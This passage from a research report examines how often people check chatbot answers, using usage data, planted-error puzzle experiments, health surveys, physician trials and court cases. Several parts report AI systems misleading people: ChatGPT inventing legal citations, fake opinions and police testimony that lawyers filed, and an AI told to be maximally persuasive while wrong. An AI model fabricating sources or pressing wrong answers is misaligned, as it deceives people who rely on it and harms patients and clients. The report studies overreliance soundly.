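The 8.7% is a share of conversations, and a yes-or-no classifier gives the same result whether a user checks one claim in twenty or all of them. The share of individual answers that people visibly checked could therefore be far lower. The classifier may also make mistakes, which matter a lot when a behaviour is rare. If people checked facts in 5% of conversations, and the classifier caught all of these but also wrongly flagged 4% of the rest, it would report 8.8%. Anthropic found that its results were stable across days of the week and across six languages, but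 a classifier that makes the same mistake every day would also give stable results.

People checked facts less often when Claude produced a finished piece of work, such as a document, an app or some code, which Anthropic calls an artifact. Users checked facts in 5.5% of the 1,209 conversations with artifacts, compared with 9.2% of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of that size in samples this large.

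Anthropic offers three possible explanations. People may see no need to further question work that looks finished. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app. Or people may test the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague.

Users with artifacts stated their goals more clearly and asked for more revisions, so a lack of effort is not a good explanation for why they checked less. Across the whole sample, users who refined Claude's work were also much more likely to question its reasoning (17.9% against 3.2%), which would suggest more checking with artifacts. Testing outside the chat could explain much of the drop for code, since running a program is the obvious way to check it, but it would explain less of the drop for written documents. Separate figures for code and documents would help to decide between the explanations,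 but Anthropic's published results combine them.

Some press coverage reported these differences as rates. ThePrint's *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI* (2026) took its headline number from the difference in how often users questioned Claude's reasoning. The actual rate was 13% in conversations with artifacts and 16.2% in those without, a difference of 3.1 points before rounding. The article made the same mistake with missing context, giving 5.2% when the actual share was 15.8%. Its headline also refers to "users", but Anthropic counted conversations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index* correctly reported percentage points, but its headline said that polished output "makes users less likely to check for errors". That is one of three explanations Anthropic gave, and the data can't show that it is the right one.

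*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a larger study of chats, found a much higher figure. It examined two public collections of conversations, mostly with ChatGPT but also with Gemini, Grok and the AI search engine Perplexity. Biswas and Lin used a language model to label people's reply to each answer. Among 368,644 replies to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked for support ("Are you sure?") or disputed the answer.

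The studies' figures of 28.7% and 8.7% differ partly because they counted different things. Biswas and Lin included objections and corrections as well as requests for evidence, while Anthropic recorded questioned reasoning and missing context separately from fact-checking. Counting Anthropic's conversations with any of these three behaviours would give a figure between 20.3%, if the behaviours overlapped as much as possible, and 44.8%, if they never overlapped. The larger study was also more likely to find scrutiny because one of its collections consists of conversations that people chose to share publicly, and catching a chatbot in a mistake is a good reason to share one. It omits the last answer in every conversation, because no reply follows it, and that may be the answer the user relied on.

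Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the top tenth questioned or disputed about 70% or more of the answers. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing. A high rate may mean that the user was careful or that the chatbot kept getting things wrong. For example, someone whose program still crashes after four suggested fixes can object to each one without being especially vigilant.

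Asking the same chatbot again is a weak check, but users seemed to have few other ways to check an answer within the chat. In the records, 31.9% of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real share must have been higher, because the public collections do not preserve all links. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's recorded answers contain an address, although Perplexity normally lists its sources.

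### A ceiling on one kind of check

Checking an answer against its cited source requires opening that source, so a complete record of clicks gives an upper limit on how often people check this way. The limit overstates checking because people also click to read more, buy something or use a tool. For Google's summaries in March 2025, it was about 1% of visits, or perhaps 3% if the record missed as many clicks as the later experiment suggests. Very few people were checking this way, however often they say they check.

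People may check more often than these records show, because they seem to do most of their checking elsewhere. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment that tracked participants' browsers, in which links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the non-AI pages visited. People interviewed about Microsoft's Copilot for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) often said they would verify its answers with an ordinary search engine, and one described going to look deeper "in the traditional way, Google".

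The different records also can't be added together to produce a total. The 1% figure for clicks is a share of page visits and the 8.7% figure for checking facts in the chat is a share of conversations, so together they don't show that about one person in ten checks. Both also leave out any checking people do in their heads or away from the screen. In the Pew data, people stopped browsing after 26% of visits to a page with a summary. If the patient read Google's summary about ibuprofen, closed her laptop and phoned a pharmacist, her visit would be one of those.

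## An experiment with planted errors: do people notice when the AI is wrong?

People can catch a mistake in an AI answer just by thinking it over, and browsing records don't show this kind of checking. Planting errors in the answers can show how often people do it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes an experiment that planted errors in ChatGPT's answers to a set of reasoning puzzles.

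### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people question the first answer that occurs to them. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Almost everyone is first drawn to ten cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman and Frederick's explanation that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and ten cents. But if the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. Checking an answer takes a few seconds and requires only the information in the question.

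Shaw and Nave gave people seven puzzles of this kind, reworded so that those who had seen the originals would not just remember the answers. Some participants had a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. Either way, it added a short explanation and sounded confident.

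### How often people followed the wrong answers

The first study took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. The other 238 solved 71% when the chatbot had the right answer and about 31% when it had the wrong one. They did not open the chat on nearly half of the puzzles, and their averages include those puzzles.

When people did open the chat, they followed the AI's answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected wrong answers nearly three times as often as right ones, so they noticed some of the errors, but they still missed most of them.

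The drop in accuracy is a better guide to the harm than the 80% follow rate, because the planted answer was the one that comes to mind anyway, and people without the chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points across all the puzzles, but people opened the chat on only 53% of them. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3/0.528) when they opened it.

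So when people asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 times in 100, but they would otherwise have solved the puzzle in only about 27 of those cases. In the other 53 or so, they would probably have made a mistake anyway. By the same calculation, a right answer from the chatbot turned failure into success about 46 times in 100.

Someone who has already settled on ten cents sees the chatbot's answer as a second opinion that confirms it. The answer is a poor check because it contains the same mistake, but the person can't tell that from reading it.

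The chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Those who had it rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for those who did not. In a later study, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People who check only when an answer seems suspicious are therefore likely to miss errors.

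People who said they trust AI opened the chat more often and followed more of its wrong answers. People who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer of them. The link with trust is hard to interpret because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over part of a task, such as a sum to a calculator, and stays in charge of the rest. They counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, but they could not observe people's thinking. The count would include someone who worked through the puzzle, arrived at ten cents and then saw the chatbot agree, so it probably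 overstates how often people stopped thinking.

### A time limit, and a bonus with feedback

In the second study, 485 people had the chatbot on every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy about equally with the chatbot (from 52% to 39%) and without it (from 47% to 33%).

The time limit hardly changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72% with the limit, 75% without). They followed right answers less often with the limit (67% instead of 80%), perhaps because some ran out of time before they could type them in. Shaw and Nave argue that a correct AI protects people from time pressure. On puzzles where the chatbot was right, the limit did reduce accuracy less for frequent users than for people who rarely used the chatbot. However, people chose how much to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other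 ways.

The third study tested whether people notice more errors when they have a reason to look for them. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and saw immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without bonuses or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%), which suggests that they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones and were not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

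Even so, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers. They solved 45% of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64% when they worked without it. This drop of 19 percentage points is larger than the other group's 12, because people who tried harder had more right answers to lose.

The study introduced the bonus and the feedback together, so it can't show which helped. Two later sets of experiments give some idea. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When people learned the correct answer after each question, they adopted the always-right AI's answer 67% of the time and the always-wrong AI's answer 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people could not tell the always-right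 AI from the always-wrong one.

Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first of these experiments, an AI gave four wrong answers in a row, and feedback showed people that each one was wrong. On a fifth question, which they had been unsure about from the start, they still adopted the AI's answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance. They had also read a warning that "the advisor may not always be correct", much like the footnote under a chatbot. The test was harsher than ordinary use in one respect, because Jones and colleagues had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible.

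Money without feedback seems to help less, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with the feedback experiments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose an AI that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, some participants earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. They asked for the AI's advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions and got 16% of the answers right. Participants with no money at stake asked for advice on 5.3 questions and got 11% right.

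Outside the laboratory, people often get no clear feedback. A patient who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and feels fine may conclude that the advice was good, even if it was wrong.

### Why the study's figures differ

Shaw and Nave also pooled their data, including a small online repeat of the first study, for a total of 1,372 people and 9,593 puzzle attempts. When people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they followed it 73% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle 20% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7% of the time.

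The 80% that most reports mention comes from the first study alone. The pooled figure is lower mainly because it includes the people with a bonus and feedback, who followed only 58% of the wrong answers. The second study also lowers it slightly.

Both figures also leave out everyone who never opened the chat. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, an article on the news site The Next Web, reported that people "accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time". That is true only of the times when people asked the chatbot. Across all the puzzles in the first study for which the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, people asked it and adopted its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798).

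In Shaw and Nave's first study, people got a little more than twice as many puzzles right when the AI was right as when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave also write that correct responding was "over 16 times greater" when the AI was right, but this is a ratio of odds from a statistical model, so it doesn't mean people got 16 times as many puzzles right.

### When accepting answers unchecked pays

These results may seem to show that people would be better off without the chatbot, but that depends on how often it is right. Let *q* be the share of its answers that are right, and suppose people go on behaving as they did in the first study. Having the chatbot then gives the same accuracy as not having it when

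71q + 31(1 − q) = 46.

This simplifies to 40q = 15, so q = 0.375. If the chatbot is right more than 37.5% of the time, people do better with it, on average, than without it. The break-even point is below 50% because a right answer raised accuracy by 25 points and a wrong one lowered it by 15.

The chatbot in the study was right about half the time, which by this formula gives the participants an accuracy of 51%. They therefore did somewhat better with the chatbot than they would have done alone, even though they missed most of its errors.

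| Group | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third study, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even for the first study is 36% when calculated from the unrounded figures. The break-even is much higher for the people with a bonus and feedback, who solved 64% of puzzles without help and so had less to gain. For them, a chatbot that was right half the time was slightly worse than having no chatbot.

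A chatbot without planted errors would do far better than this on such puzzles. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2023 test with 150 new puzzles of the same type, where people got 38% right and ChatGPT-4 got 96%. If the chatbot in the first study had been right 96% of the time, the formula gives participants an accuracy of about 69%. Someone who asked it every time and accepted every answer would have scored 96%. Most of the remaining mistakes would come from people who didn't open the chat or rejected a right answer, which is called underreliance.

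Whether it was irrational to accept the answers unchecked also depends on what people knew and what they stood to lose. As given earlier, a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. People in the first study lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so they had little reason to spend even a few seconds checking it.

In the third study, a wrong answer cost some people 20 cents. If they expected ChatGPT to be wrong 4% of the time, a check that always caught the error was worth 0.8 cents on average, hardly enough to justify the effort. ChatGPT was actually wrong half the time, so the check was worth 10 cents. They could have learned this from the feedback they received, but they had only seven puzzles. Someone who opened the chat on half of them might have seen one or two wrong answers before the study ended.

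Shaw and Nave accept much of this. They write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a statistically better system may even be optimal. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". He worries that people may gradually lose the ability to judge for themselves, which a single-session experiment can't test.

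The break-even calculation has a weakness that matters more for everyday use. It treats all mistakes as equally bad and assumes that people without AI would have given some answer anyway, when they could often have admitted that they didn't know. Marcoccia and colleagues gave people that option and found that access to AI made them much less likely to use it. In their first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it.

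In the version with money at stake, people without AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while people with AI lost about six cents, partly because they replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses. The film questions are a worst case, and Marcoccia and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree if the AI were usually right. But not knowing is useful for the patient with back pain if it leads her to call a pharmacist.

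### From puzzles to ordinary questions

Participants had no independent source to consult. They worked in private cubicles, or online with an instruction not to use outside help, so the experiment tested only whether people catch errors by thinking. People who would normally look up an important answer could not do so. Other researchers have since run experiments in which participants could search the web, and some have given wrong advice to physicians, who have more knowledge to check it against.

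In other ways the puzzles made checking unusually easy. The bat and ball question contains everything a person needs to check the answer, whereas the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril doesn't. People who miss errors they could find with simple arithmetic seem unlikely to catch ones that require medical knowledge. On the other hand, Shaw and Nave planted the most tempting error available. Many real chatbot mistakes are less tempting, and some are absurd.

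Some participants may have lacked the skill to check. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) describes a long-running criticism that scores on such puzzles depend largely on numerical ability instead of a willingness to reflect. If so, a person might have doubted the chatbot and still been unable to find the right answer. But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy without the chatbot was 22 points higher among people with a bonus and feedback. Many of the others could presumably have solved more puzzles by trying harder.

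The chatbot was wrong half the time, far more often than people are used to on simple puzzles. These frequent errors may have made participants more alert, especially when they got feedback. But if the same chatbot had served them well for months in ordinary use, they may have followed its wrong answers for that reason. They might have been more careful with a chatbot they knew to be unreliable.

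Shaw does not present the study as a measure of everyday behaviour. He calls it "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", and he and Nave plan field studies in medicine, law and education (Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*).

Other researchers already use the term "surrender" more widely. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) applies it to students who spent less time on maths problems after generative AI arrived and retained less of what they practised. That pattern fits the term, but it does not show whether the students would have noticed a wrong answer. They may have copied answers they had good reason to think were right.

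## Health questions: do people check more when the stakes are high?

If people followed the rule of checking every important answer, they would check medical answers more than most others, because a mistake about a medicine can do lasting harm. In the puzzle experiments, a 20-cent bonus combined with feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, which gives some reason to expect more checking when the stakes are high. But someone who asks about a medicine usually lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake.

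A good test would follow the same people as they ask the same chatbot about recipes and about medicines, and count how often they check each kind of answer. Most of the available studies cover only health, or measure trust instead of checking.

### Suspicion of medical answers

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 Americans who use AI at least monthly what motivates them to double-check an answer. An important or high-stakes subject was chosen as a reason by 38.9%, while more wanted to be sure of the facts for themselves (58.5%) or before passing them on (52.2%). Respondents could choose several reasons, but some who chose being sure of the facts may also have had an important subject in mind, so 38.9% is probably an underestimate of how many people check because the stakes are high.

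In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verify AI answers and 51% said they do so selectively. One respondent said they were more likely to verify "the greater the impact of an incorrect answer", the less they knew about the subject, and the less logical the answer seemed. These criteria are close to the condition p × d × L > c, but they leave out the time and effort needed to check.

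Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people. Each saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about houseplant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure medicine. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct dose.

People were slightly more suspicious of the medical answers. On a five-point scale of accuracy, those who also saw a signal of the chatbot's confidence rated the medical answers 3.60 on average, compared with 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for physics. But they were no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the subject was medical. Although one of the errors was a fivefold overdose, wrong answers across all three subjects scored only slightly lower than correct ones, at 3.63 compared with 3.78.

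General suspicion could still protect people if it led them to look up the dose, but the experiment measured only their impressions. The medical answers also ended with advice to consult a professional, which may have lowered the ratings by itself.

People do not always trust AI less on serious subjects. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted AI at least somewhat on each of five subjects, including health and the law, but only 38% did on personal relationships. But a 2024 poll by KFF, an American non-profit that researches health policy, found less trust where the stakes were higher, with 29% trusting chatbots on health and 54% on practical tasks such as cooking.

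### What people do after asking about health

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults said they use them to find out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

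In Pew's report, 47% of people who use chatbots for health find the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% find it somewhat helpful. The report gives no figures on how often they check it, and helpfulness ratings are a poor substitute. A patient who is wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets might still call the answer very helpful.

KFF (2026) asked about one kind of check, following up with a professional, in a poll of 1,343 American adults in February and March. Among those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year, 58% said they later followed up with a doctor or other health care provider. Among those who had used it for mental health advice, 42% said they followed up with a professional. Both figures are high, given how expensive it is to see a professional.

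But many of these people would have seen a doctor anyway. Among people who used AI for health, 28% said a major reason was getting test results before they could discuss them with a provider. Someone who asked fifty questions in the year and saw a doctor about one of them could also count as having followed up. The 42% who did not see a doctor about their physical health, though, may have checked the answer elsewhere or asked about something minor, such as a cold. The published results don't show how many people acted on the AI's answer alone.

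Young adults were less likely to see a doctor after asking AI about their physical health. Among people aged 18 to 29, 36% had asked AI about their physical health, and 21% had asked and not seen a doctor afterwards. So about 58% of the young users did not follow up with a doctor, compared with 42% of users of all ages. The young users may have had less serious complaints, but they were also the most likely to have trouble getting an appointment.

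In a second poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Of these monthly users, 69% were confident they could tell whether health information from AI is true. KFF suggests that this confidence may be why few users of AI or social media validate what they read. But its published figures on checking cover only social media, where 36% of users follow up with a doctor at least most of the time, so they don't measure how often people check chatbots' answers.

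The best survey evidence that people check more on health questions comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. In April 2025, 65% of Americans who look up health questions online said they always or often follow links beyond an AI summary, and 8% said they rarely or never do. In the Reuters Institute's survey, which was not about health, a third said they always or often click the links.

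The two surveys' questions differ, because Annenberg's also covers links to other resources on the page. People may also feel more pressure to appear careful about their health. Browsing records show clicks on the cited links in only about 1% of visits, so the true rate for health is surely far below 65%. It may still be higher than for other subjects, because people presumably exaggerate in both surveys.

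Only 12% of people who search for health information online always or often discuss it with their doctor, and 46% rarely or never do. A third said appointments usually leave too little time for it. In many of the visits that KFF counted, the doctor may therefore have assessed the problem without hearing what the chatbot had suggested.

However, a small, early survey found little checking of health information from chatbots. Yun and Bickmore (2025) asked 297 people, recruited online, where they get health information and what they do with it. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 12 cross-checked the information and 30 followed the advice. Both shares were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media.

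With only 63 users, the true rate of cross-checking could be anywhere from about 11% to 30%. A low rate is less worrying when people don't intend to follow the advice, but 30 users did follow it. Since only 12 users cross-checked, between 18 and 30 followed the advice without cross-checking.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

If patients miss errors mainly because they lack medical knowledge, doctors should catch most of them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

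Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult both ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional diagnostic resources, so they could check the chatbot's answers independently. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the chatbot, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

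Three reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those who received advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

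These averages understate the effect of each error, because half of the second group's cases contained no errors. If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62% of the altered ones. That is roughly three fewer correct diagnoses in every ten altered cases than there would have been without the errors.

The trial can't show whether the training helped, since every doctor had received it. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors shown planted errors did better or worse than they would have alone. Mistakes in the trial harmed no patients, so the doctors may have been less careful than they are at work.

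The same team's follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases and advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, and a traffic light and accuracy rating for each recommendation, generated by three other models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result suggests some of the doctors could deal with errors if they had a reason to look at a particular case. The trial introduced the signals together, so it can't separate their effects.

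Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the product's credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

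People may miss an error even when they read the sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions each. They first answered each question alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could keep or change their own.

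The assistant raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the assistant was wrong. Of these, the physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

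So checking an answer against its source worked well when the source looked irrelevant but badly when it looked relevant. A passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. This means that *d*, the chance in the formula that a check reveals the error, can be low even for a specialist who reads every cited passage. The numbers are small, though, and the physicians were told not to consult anything else. They may also have found a passage more convincing because they already doubted their own answer.

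The physicians also sometimes relied on the assistant too little. In 61 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and the assistant right, they did not adopt the correct answer. In this study, underreliance left more answers wrong than overreliance did.

### Why patients often cannot check

A patient without medical training can't easily tell what an answer has left out, and if two websites disagree about ibuprofen, she may not know which one applies to her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to confirm. If this holds for patients, they will be most likely to defer to AI on the health questions they find hardest to check.

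Stronger warnings don't solve this problem. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary disclaimer with a series of cards that described the risks of chatbots. Some of the cards also explained what causes those risks or applied them to health. The cards lowered people's trust in AI for health information by nearly half a standard deviation, but did not make them more confident about when to rely on it. That confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among people who dislike analytical thinking.

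Zhou and colleagues argue that people often can't verify a medical answer, so the more useful decision may be whether to ask a chatbot that question at all. This is a reasonable alternative to the rule, but it also requires some medical judgment. The patient with back pain would have to realise that a question about a common painkiller is risky.

A doctor could confirm or correct an AI's answer, but many people ask AI because they can't easily see a doctor. In KFF's poll from February and March, 19% of people who used AI for health said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% cited not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% had no provider or could not get an appointment. Among those with household incomes below $40,000, 32% could not afford to see a provider.

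Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports that, in the same poll, 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for health information, compared with 31% of insured adults. The gap comes from mental health, for which 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults had used AI. For physical health, KFF found no difference between the two groups.

Lack of time can also keep people from checking. PBS interviewed an assistant school principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week and asks ChatGPT and Copilot whether an ailment justifies time off for an appointment. "I just don't necessarily have the time," she said of problems that seem minor. If a chatbot wrongly tells her that a symptom is harmless, she will probably skip the appointment that would have revealed the mistake.

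### When an unchecked answer is better than the alternative

An imperfect answer may help someone who would otherwise get no advice. In a hypothetical group of 100 people with the same symptom, ten need a doctor, but without advice all 100 would stay at home because a visit is expensive. They ask a chatbot, which tells eight of the ten to see a doctor but also sends 15 of the other 90. If everyone follows its advice, the chatbot is wrong about 17 people, whereas staying at home would have been wrong for only ten. But eight sick people get treatment, while 15 others make an unnecessary visit.

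If the same hundred people would all have seen a doctor without the chatbot, using it saves 75 of them an unnecessary visit, but two sick people stay home. So whether it is wise to rely on the chatbot depends on both how often it is wrong and what people would have done without it.

People use AI for health questions both alongside a doctor and in place of one. HealthDay (2026) reports on a West Health-Gallup survey of more than 5,500 Americans in late 2025. More than half said they use AI to supplement their care, before or after seeing a doctor. Among people who had used it for health in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a visit and 14% said they were unable to. None of these surveys recorded whether people ended up healthier, so they can't show how often AI advice was better than no advice.

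Accepting an AI's answer can be better than having a doctor review it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose, some with a language model and some without. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so doctors who accepted its answers would have done better, on average, than those who also used their own judgment.

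This advantage may not carry over to patients, because they might leave out some of the relevant facts that the written cases contained.

Some good checks are quick and inexpensive. The patient with back pain can phone a pharmacist, usually for free, and the call may take five minutes. If her back hurts at two in the morning, she may have only the chatbot and her own guess, and the chatbot's answer is probably more reliable if she tells it about all her medicines. She can also wait until the pharmacy opens before taking the ibuprofen.

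## Lawyers: a duty to check, and penalties for not checking

A lawyer who asks a chatbot for court decisions to cite has a professional duty to check them and years of training in how to read them, unlike the patient who asks about ibuprofen, who has no duty to check the answer and may not know how. Lawyers can also catch one kind of mistake quickly, by looking up whether a cited case exists. If people always checked when they had the means and a strong reason, court filings would contain almost no invented cases.

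Many court filings have cited cases that AI invented. The first to become famous was in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such filings, records that the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

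### Four checks on one citation

A brief, a lawyer's written argument to a court, cites earlier decisions to support its claims about the law. In January 2026, a brief in Delaware cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that people who manage a company for others nearly always have personal financial interests aligned with the company's. To check that citation, a lawyer has to find out whether the case exists, contains any words quoted from it, supports the principle, and is still good law.

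Finding out whether the case exists takes seconds. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, lets anyone look up a citation for free. It also has a tool for software developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million others (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *Perconti* passes this test. Checking a quotation takes a little longer, because the lawyer has to open the decision and search for the words.

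Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the principle. *Perconti* does not contain the principle, but it is about using company money for personal benefit, so it looks relevant to a lawyer who only skims it. Passages that looked relevant also misled the physicians in the dermatology study.

Finally, a later court may have overturned the decision. Lawyers look this up in a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Commercial citators require a paid subscription, though Free Law Project is building a free one.

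The quick test therefore catches only the crudest error. Looking up 30 citations in a brief at a minute each takes half an hour, while reading each decision for 20 minutes takes ten hours, possibly more time than the AI saved. In a 2025 appeal ruling reprinted by APTA (2025), the American public transport association, the judges found that nearly all the legal quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The brief attributed them to published cases, so a lookup could have found the cases without revealing that the quotations were fake.

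Some mistakes are outside the citations. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Someone had to compare the brief with the trial record to catch that. Hicks also describes tests of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to notice such a concession.

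### What the rules require

Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have a basis in the law. The rule is much older than chatbots, and Judge Castel applied it in *Mata*, pointing out that a fake opinion is not existing law. Many state courts have a similar rule.

In July 2024 the American Bar Association, the main professional body for US lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on how the existing duties of competence and honesty apply to generative AI. Lawyers must review AI output, including citations, before they submit it to a court. For other work, how much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate does not have to reread the whole set.

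This is more lenient than a rule that every important answer must be checked, because it lets lawyers use evidence about *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong. A lawyer who tests a sample has far better evidence than most chatbot users get. The evidence has to come from a test because a product's reputation is a poor guide. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that AI research tools made for lawyers hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they search real legal databases. Those tools have probably improved since.

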